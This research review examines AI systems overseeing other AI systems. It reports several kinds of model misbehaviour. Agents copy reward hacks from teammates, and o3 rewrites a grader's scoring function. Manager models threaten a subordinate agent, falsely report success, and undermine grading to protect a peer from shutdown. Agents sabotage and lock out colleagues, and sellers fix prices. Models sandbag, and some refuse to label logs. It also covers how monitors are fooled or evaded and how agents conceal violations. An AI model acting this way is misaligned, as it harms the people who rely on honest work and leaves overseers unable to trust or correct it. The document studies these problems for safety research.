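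The main attraction is that the right answers come from running a program, so Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'". No judge decides whether an investigation was impressive, so an auditor would not be rewarded for impressing one with made-up alarming findings. But a program's output can be accurate and still not answer the question. In the sandbagging example, the gap depends on another model's ratings, and the label might make the subject more cautious or brief even if it isn't trying to do badly. Much of the difficulty would shift from grading the checker to writing the right program.

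The first stage also uses experiments on one subject model. Even if the plan works for that model, Transluce would still need to find out how much of the training to repeat for the next one.

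## What released models do about misconduct by other models

The trained auditors learned from a reward that their developers chose and described, whereas a released model has gone through many stages of training, and outsiders rarely know all of them. Researchers can have a released model work with one that cheats and see whether it joins in, stays silent or speaks up, but they can't see which part of its training caused that behavior.

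### When only cheating passes the test

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test had a mistake that made correct code always fail it. The instructions forbade agents from bypassing the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test instead of solving the problem.

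Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. In most versions, software marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. The total of 20,111 counts an agent once for each round it worked, and about 80% of it comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Of the luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the statement.

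Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. One accepted cheat in the record also made other OpenAI models cheat more often. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time after seeing one, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra did so 58% of the time, up from 17%.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It got no reward for reporting, and in the inspection game a checker who gets no reward for catching violations never inspects, so the reporting looks like a habit left by training. But the instructions had invited reports of faulty tests, and Opus did not report the teammate who had exploited the fault. The result is good evidence that Opus resists a bad example, but weaker evidence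 that it would act against another agent's misconduct.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured how often agents with a cheating teammate mentioned the cheating in their final report. The rate depended much more on the model than on whether the agent was told to expect an auditor. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90.0% of reports, and in 96.7% when told to expect an auditor. Claude Sonnet did so in 86.7% either way, while the other models ranged from 0% to 20%. Across all models, expecting an auditor raised the rate only from 29.0% to 31.0%, which could be chance. A mention in the final report may come too late if other agents have already copied the cheat.

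### Warnings that work, until the cheat is accepted

Vaid's experiments show how much an earlier warning can help, but not whether agents would give one on their own, because Vaid planted the warnings. In the largest experiment, agents worked in networks of 256, and each saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Those 64 agents posted warnings that the test was faulty in some networks and stayed silent in others. The record didn't label any code as accepted.

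After three rounds, 30% of the remaining agents were cheating in the silent networks and 12% in the networks with warnings. Cheating passed between neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The benefit of the warnings may be specific to this set-up, because planted honest agents made up a quarter of each network and the comparison comes from a single programming problem. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater.

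Smaller teams gave a similar result. With one cheater among six teammates and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Luna wrote each planted warning from a fixed prompt.

A warning helped much less once the software had accepted the cheat. After reading it, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the same warning was about an unlabelled cheat. Adding to the record that an audit had overturned the decision and penalised the cheater only reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for luna.

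Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. Agents also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code keeps failing, and they still know how after someone condemns the cheat.

The second explanation suggests a problem for any checker that leaves rejected work visible. In one experiment, Vaid appointed a luna agent as reviewer. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. It is unclear how many of them copied it, because luna cheated 6% or 44% of the time without any example, depending on whether its instructions mentioned acceptance.

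The reviewer and the workers were the same model, Luna. It could evidently recognise cheating when reviewing code, but it cheated about a third of the time when writing code. Making a model a checker may therefore bring out judgement that it already has but doesn't otherwise use. However, the reviewer's record on cheats doesn't show how much honest code it would also have rejected.

Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying. Starting again with a new agent seems to reduce cheating. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat and then continued to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, again compared with 32%.

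### A different ranking of models

Not every Claude model behaves like Opus 5.5. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to produce small open models that cheated by manipulating the testing software. They then gave these models' code to 14 other models as reference material for new tasks. They confirmed each cheat by checking that the code passed the ordinary tests but failed a stricter version on which the trick didn't work.

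One of the cheats looked like ordinary test files, and the other looked out of place in a solution. With ten reference programs, the larger commercial models copied them at these rates:

| Model | Test-file cheat, first attempt | Out-of-place cheat, first attempt | Test-file cheat, after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
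| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

(The last column covers only tasks on which the model's first attempt failed.)

Here an OpenAI model copied least and a Claude model copied most, the reverse of Vaid's result. The two studies share no target models, so they don't contradict each other, but together they rule out a simple ranking of companies. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because Vaid's honest agents could never pass all the tests, and GPT-5.5 was much more likely to cheat after failing. In one of Vaid's experiments, just seeing six honest teammates fail raised luna's cheating rate from zero to 14%.

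Hu and colleagues counted how often models copied cheats, not how often they reported them, so a low copying rate does not amount to oversight. Some of the weaker models may also have copied little because they couldn't make the cheat work.

#### Managers that prefer the cheat

Hu and colleagues also tested models in supervisory roles. An orchestrator chose one of four coders for each task after looking at their earlier code and how often it had passed the tests. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. The cheater had a better test record, so an orchestrator could prefer it without cheating or approving of cheating.

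In another experiment, a model combined the work of one cheating coder and three honest ones. The combined work rarely included the cheating code if an honest coder had also passed the tests, but it often did when no honest coder had. A supervisor that relies on test results will miss the cheating that the tests miss.

A separate verifier blocked most of the cheats. Telling the verifier that the code had passed the tests made most models approve more cheats, much as the "accepted" label swayed Vaid's workers. Even the verifiers that let almost no cheats through rejected some honest solutions.

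Those false alarms affect how cheating spreads. Hu and colleagues model a chain in which each agent reads k programs that passed the tests in the previous round. If θ is the chance that an agent copies a cheat when one of the k programs contains it, and u is the chance that it solves the task honestly when none does, then a small share of cheats grows or shrinks each round by a factor of about

R = kθ / u

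Suppose agents read five programs and have a 10% chance of copying a cheat. On easy tasks, where u is 80%, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out. On hard tasks, where u is 30%, R is about 1.7 and cheating spreads, because there is less honest work to dilute it.

A verifier changes R by blocking some programs before the next agent reads them. If it passes a share a of the cheats and a share b of the honest work, it multiplies R by a/b. A verifier that passes 10% of cheats and 80% of honest work divides R by eight, which stops the spread even on the hard tasks. One that passes half of each leaves R unchanged, because it removes the same share of honest work as of cheats. Vaid's reviewer experiment suggests that this calculation holds only if agents never see the work that the verifier blocked.

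### Models in charge of other models

A supervisor can also behave badly. Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), a research group, tested this in 2026 with Manager Coercion Bench. The model under test needs a simple office task done by another agent, Atlas, which will be decommissioned if the task isn't done. Atlas politely refuses every time. The model can keep asking, report that the task failed, or falsely report that it is complete. When it writes to Atlas, it tags its message with one of nine levels of pressure, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

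The researchers tested six models three times on each of ten tasks. When cast as a colleague of Atlas, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro together made existential threats in 89 of 120 conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 together did so in 1 of 60. Only Grok and Gemini falsely reported success. Each did so in at least 20 of 30 conversations when it had no option to report failure honestly. When they had that option, Gemini did so once and Grok never did.

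Coercing a subordinate and deceiving a superior are separate tendencies, since GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek threatened Atlas but reported the outcome honestly. Giving models an honest way to report failure almost eliminated false reports but didn't reduce the threats.

Models made threats more often when they had more authority. When the researchers hid the list of pressure levels, the four models that made threats did so in 109 of 240 conversations (45%) as colleagues and 166 of 240 (69%) as managers. The rate for colleagues was higher when the list was shown, at 89 of 120 (74%), so seeing threats listed as an option may have encouraged models to make them.

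Another objection, from a reader of CaML's summary, was that telling Atlas about its decommissioning could be a helpful warning. CaML replied that models also escalated to the top level when the scenario didn't mention decommissioning, though some did so less often. The comparison between companies is also weakened because Atlas was Claude Haiku 4.5 in nearly every test. The Claude managers were usually dealing with another Claude, which might have made them gentler.

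The benchmark measures whether people can rely on a supervising model's account of its team. The scenario provides little evidence about how well models check for misconduct in the ordinary sense, because Atlas is open about its refusal and the manager has nothing to detect.

### Going easy on a peer

Leniency can make a supervisor unreliable too. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes undermined its assigned task to protect another model from shutdown. In some scenarios, that task was to grade the other model's work, and an honest grade would have led to the shutdown.

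Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that critics of the scenarios suggested the results might reflect how the researchers designed the experiment, and that the models might have recognised a simulation. Others thought the study treated AI too much like people. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't imply a motive.

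Earlier studies found that models resisted their own shutdown, but Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind saw this behaviour almost disappear when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team did arrange for the model to learn about its past relationship with the peer, which gave it information it could act on.

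*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found effects in the same direction as the original results in most of the scenarios it repeated, though some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. When it replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, the models protected the human about as much. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and suggests a more general cause, perhaps a reluctance to give a verdict that will hurt someone. If so, a model might grade more honestly if it didn't know what a low grade would lead to, which would be easy to test.

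The replication also offers rare evidence about where the disposition comes from, because it tested a small version of OLMo-3 at three points in its later training. The combined rate of protective behaviour was 16.3% after training on example replies, 17.5% after training on preferences between replies, and 15.1% in the final model. The later stages changed which behaviours appeared but barely changed the total, so in this model the tendency was already present after the first of these stages. The researchers couldn't test the model before that stage because it couldn't use the necessary tools.

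There is even less evidence for commercial models. Kahn notes that in Claude's published constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, the company commits to trying to preserve the weights of retired models. This might give Claude the idea that deletion is something to prevent, although the document contains no instruction to protect other models.

### Taking a colleague for a saboteur

Some agents instead act against misconduct that hasn't occurred. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of the same Claude model had access to one piece of software. Each copy had to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. The copies kept undoing one another's work.

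All the models tested quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They responded with sabotage, for example by locking the others out or disguising their own programs. The conflict began as a false alarm, with each agent punishing others that were only following instructions. An agent that is quick to act against misconduct can do a lot of damage if it doesn't first ask what the other agent was told to do.

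In 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. More capable models weren't always gentler, since Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

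Anthropic also tested whether models notice a dishonest source when they haven't been warned that there might be one. A listener had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle work out who was lying. Newer models did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This is evidence about how well models detect deception, but not about whether they report it, because the listener's only task was to choose well.

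Detecting a problem may achieve little if the rest of the group won't listen. In another experiment, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. An agent that was the only one to see a colleague cheat would have similar difficulty persuading its group.

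In a pricing game, by contrast, the agents fixed prices without needing to be persuaded. When three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit, could talk privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Price-fixing helps every seller and hurts only the customers, so no seller has a reason to report it.

Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting." When its researchers wanted dependable checking in a search for security flaws in open-source software, they assigned it, asking 45 agents to review one another's findings and appointing a separate arbiter to decide whether each flaw was new and real.

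### A supervisor appointed by rule

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, also assigned the job. Their system, Station, is a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own questions, run experiments, publish papers and exchange messages. An earlier version worked on problems with a clear score, but the broader scientific questions in this study had no score to show which lines of work were worth continuing. Du and Chung worried that the agents would drift towards easier questions and persuade themselves that these were important.

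They therefore added a Supervisor. If the post is vacant when an agent running on a GPT model publishes a paper, the software appoints that agent. The new Supervisor can no longer run experiments or publish, so it has no research of its own to favour over supervising. Every other agent must submit a proposal and commit to it for at least 60 of the run's 300 time steps. The Supervisor meets each agent regularly and refuses nearly all requests to change direction early. Its instructions forbid it to suggest research topics.

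The Supervisor enforces a commitment, and an agent that breaks it by changing topic may be acting in good faith, so this is neither error-checking nor misconduct-checking in the usual sense. The role is also fully "written in", down to the wording of the pledge each agent must make. Station's agents could already have supervised one another through private mail, a public forum and a chat room, but Du and Chung don't report whether any of them tried.

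Du and Chung measured progress by taking the main questions of three published papers, withholding the findings and counting how many the agents rediscovered. Station rediscovered 75.8% of the 11 findings on whether a game-playing AI makes internal plans. Without the Supervisor, it rediscovered 57.9%, or about two fewer findings, and its projects lasted an average of 55.5 time steps instead of 67.0.

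This difference can't be attributed to the Supervisor alone, because the weaker version also lacked "Meta Reflection", a step in which agents periodically reassess their work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. Du and Chung didn't remove either feature separately, and they ran each version only three times on this one question.

A strict supervisor can also hold agents to a bad idea. A researcher on the original paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The Supervisor has instructions to approve most first proposals and then enforce them, so an agent with a poor proposal could spend a fifth of the run on it.

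## Whether learned checking carries over to new systems and settings

Du and Chung tested their Supervisor on one research question with one group of agents. A checker in ordinary use has to cope with more change than that, and the changes come in four steps:

1. New tasks. The work is unfamiliar, but the workers and their errors are much the same.
2. Stronger workers. The worker is more capable than the ones the checker learned on, or than the checker itself.
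3. Shared errors. The worker and the checker tend to get the same things wrong.
4. Deception. The checker learned on honest mistakes, and the worker now hides what it has done.

Most of the results so far concern the first step. The self-organising teams' strategies worked on new competition problems, but with the same three models. The Conductor adapted to smaller teams, but their members all came from the team it had trained with. Mohsin's coding checker was tested on other systems' natural mistakes, but it rejected a smaller share of those than of the kind of error it had trained on. The skills of Rosu and Wang's auditor carried over to AuditBench's models, which had learned to deny their hidden behaviour. But the auditor had trained on hidden behaviour from the start, so this doesn't test whether a checker trained only on honest mistakes could also detect hidden behaviour.

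Even within one kind of task, a monitor's measured performance can depend heavily on how researchers generate the test cases. The AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them.

### Stronger workers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how checking changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play games in which a checker tries to expose or stop a worker, and rated the players with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. Each model got two ratings per game, one as checker and one as worker, because a model can be better in one role than in the other. If the worker's rating is g points above the checker's, the checker wins with probability

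1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

A checker with the same rating as the worker wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their account, skill at a game stays flat and very low until general ability reaches some level. It then rises linearly with ability until the model has mastered the game, after which extra ability makes no difference. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy.

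The four main games were closer to real oversight. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the worker hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the checker inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the outcome.

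| Game | Worker's rating as general ability rises | Checker's rating as general ability rises | Checker's success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

(The last column allows for a chain of checkers, described below, where a chain helps.)

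The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable workers did better because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable models, so this result is a little less worrying than it looks.

#### A chain of checkers

A chain of models can be used to supervise a model far more capable than the first checker. A trusted model checks a somewhat more capable one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every link has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each link.

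In one of the paper's examples, the final worker is 500 points above the first checker in general ability and 300 points above it in skill at the game. A checker would therefore be 200 points ahead of a worker of equal general ability. By the formula, checking the final worker directly succeeds 15% of the time. Adding a model halfway between the two creates a chain of two links, each with a skill gap of 50 points. Each link succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With four links, the checker is 75 points ahead at each link and succeeds 61% of the time, but all four links succeed only 14% of the time. The best chain has two links, and it succeeds only slightly more often than a direct check.

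Chains are more useful in games where checking is much easier than evading the check. Suppose the checker's advantage at equal ability were 700 points and the total gap in general ability were 1,000. A direct check would succeed 15% of the time, but a chain of six links would succeed 76% of the time. Even then, for a chain of five links to succeed 90% of the time, each link has to succeed about 98% of the time, which takes a lead of about 670 points.

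Engels and colleagues measured the results of single games and used them to calculate the results for chains. The calculation assumes that the links are independent and that a checker that wins its game has made the next model trustworthy. The study did not run a chain in which one model, once checked, was trusted to check the next.

The models also got their roles from prompts, so the study measures how checking depends on general ability, not how well a trained checker keeps up. Training can make a checker much better than its general ability would predict. Rosu and Wang's small auditor, for example, roughly matched a much more capable model. But the advantage may not last if the worker keeps training. The verifier mentioned earlier went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the worker improved, a loss equivalent to about 400 Elo points relative to that worker.

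#### Less to read

These ratings also depend on what the checker can see, and it may see less of newer models' reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A checker that relies on written reasoning would lose evidence as it fell behind the models it checks in skill. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

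### Workers that share the checker's errors

A checker can be as capable as the worker and still miss its mistakes if both misunderstand the same things. A measure of this overlap has to correct for accuracy, because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91% instead, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a score of 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a refined version of this score, called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent ones would.

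Researchers had nine judge models mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a more accurate model should get higher marks and also tends to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

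The judges were all open models from 2024, so the size of the bias may have changed. Models still share some mistakes, however. At the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, NVIDIA's verifiers and a jury of other companies' models overrated solutions to the same two problems.

#### Why a second checker may add little

The value of adding a second checker depends on whether it misses different errors from the first. Suppose a worker makes 100 errors and each checker misses 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the second checker catches 16 of the 20 errors that the first one missed, leaving 4 that get past both.

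Now suppose that no model of this kind can recognise 10 of the 100 errors, and that each checker misses another 10 at random from the remaining 90. Each checker still misses 20, but both miss about 11 of the same errors, so the second catches only about 9 of the 20 that the first misses. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44. Adding more checkers of the same kind could never reduce the missed errors below 10 in 100, whereas five independent checkers would together miss about 3 in 10,000.

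The second checker may also add false alarms. If each checker flags 5% of sound work, independently of the other, and one flag is enough to reject it, the team rejects nearly 10% of sound work. In the gain formula, f almost doubles, while d rises from 80% to 89% instead of 96%.

Using a checker from a different model family should help, but perhaps less over time, because different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

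Similarity between models also affects how much one can learn from another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that, across 12 pairs of models, a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels improved more on tasks where the two differed more. A checker may therefore learn less when a similar model labels its training data.

### From honest mistakes to deception

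A deceptive worker can respond to checks by hiding what it did, unlike a worker that makes an honest mistake. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can take an unauthorised action and then try to conceal it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but also encourage the agent to conceal the remaining ones more thoroughly. Audits deter violations only if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.

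The inspection game illustrates how much concealment could matter. In the earlier version, the worker gained 1 from an undetected violation and lost 4 if caught, so inspecting just over 20% of the time was enough to make violations unprofitable. If the worker can give up 0.2 to cut the chance that an inspection detects a violation from 100% to 25%, the checker has to inspect 64% of the time. Concealment benefits the worker once the inspection rate exceeds about 5%, so the worker would learn to hide violations even under fairly light inspection. These predictions are about an agent that responds to incentives, and they don't show how often real models conceal things.

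#### AI auditors and agents' logs

An auditor often has to judge a worker from a log of what it did. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested released models in this role using MALT, a collection of logs from AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, built MALT and had people label part of it for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson reran METR's original test with two of the same models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They kept the prompt as close as possible to METR's.

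OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking and between 71% and 81% of the sandbagging.

Some of the cheating was easy to recognise. In one log, OpenAI's o3 noticed that its code shared a software library with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. In its written reasoning, o3 explained why this would give it a perfect score. All the auditors flagged the cheating.

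The sandbagging was mostly artificial. Typically, a model had instructions to sabotage its task, and someone then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. Sandbagging trained into a model's weights may be much harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tested the models' behaviour, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but couldn't reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second team judged whole models and Hall and Thompson's auditors judged individual logs. But a company deciding whether to trust a new model faces a problem more like the second team's.

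Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals. Still, a company that replaced its auditor with a newer model could get the same refusal without changing anything else.

#### Believing the worker

A checker can also go wrong by accepting the worker's account of events. Hall and Thompson's study grew out of METR's investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The swarm of AI agents that carried out the hack left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI models to help analyse the evidence. METR warned that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

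Klain (2026), in *Confidently Incorrect*, describes a more measurable case from Anthropic's review of its own security incidents, in which an AI monitor read more than 140,000 transcripts. Claude's written reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Extra flags can be wrong, but when the monitor could read the reasoning, it missed the behaviour Anthropic was looking for.

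This could be a particular weakness of checkers that learned on honest mistakes. A worker that makes an honest mistake usually explains what it was trying to do, and a checker that trusts the explanation will often find the error faster. That trust would also make the checker easy to mislead if the explanation were dishonest or, as perhaps with Claude, sincere but mistaken. Visible reasoning can therefore help or mislead a checker, but removing it from every review would have hidden o3's admission about the scoring function.

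### False alarms at realistic rates

The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on how common misconduct is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public data set and from Transluce's own use. About 2% included a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% included a severe case of evading monitoring. Adding a checker also gives agents something new to misreport, and some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

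Suppose an auditor catches 80% of one of these behaviours at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 sessions, 200 would include severe misconduct, and the auditor would catch 160. It would also flag 490 of the other 9,800 sessions, or about three false alarms for every real catch. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% to produce only one false alarm per catch. OpenTools gives a somewhat better ratio for the study it describes, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, but people would still have to read a great many logs that contain no misconduct.

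Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable where catching nearly every case is essential, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. In the example, the auditor would flag 6.5% of all sessions, but someone who knew its error rates could calculate the true rate of 2% from that figure.

That estimate, however, depends on the auditor's error rates being the same in the new setting as on the test logs. If the real false-alarm rate there were 4%, flagging 6.5% of sessions would imply that 3.3% of all sessions included misconduct. If it were 6%, the figure would be 0.7%. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate could therefore make the 2% estimate about 40% too low or about three times too high, so a company would need people to label a random sample of its own logs before relying on such an estimate.

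### Whether trained dispositions carry over

Recognising misconduct is of little use unless the checker also tends to act on it. Research on training this tendency has focused on models' own behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude models misbehaved in invented dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

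The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. With a larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1%.

A very different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked just as well. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gave advice. After this training, the model behaved better when it faced dilemmas itself and did better on a broader automated audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Together, these lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefits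 of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic, and writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from a statement of research priorities, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with much of what Kutasov and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

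Other results are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about misaligned AI became less aligned in settings close to those documents. This effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. Anthropic's experiments used different documents and a different model, and either difference could explain why the effects lasted there but faded in OpenAI's.

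The choice of documents seems to matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models could end up with different values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced those problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In that last test, the training method carried over to the larger models, but each model still has to go through the training itself.

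These studies all measured a model's own conduct, and none tested whether it would check or report another system. The advice experiment comes closest, because Claude practised judging someone else's dilemma. But the researchers then tested how Claude acted when it faced a dilemma itself, whereas oversight would require it to apply its own good standards to another system's work.

Vaid's experiments suggest that good conduct and good checking don't always go together. OpenAI's luna model judged cheating strictly as a reviewer but often cheated as a worker, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated but didn't report a teammate who had.
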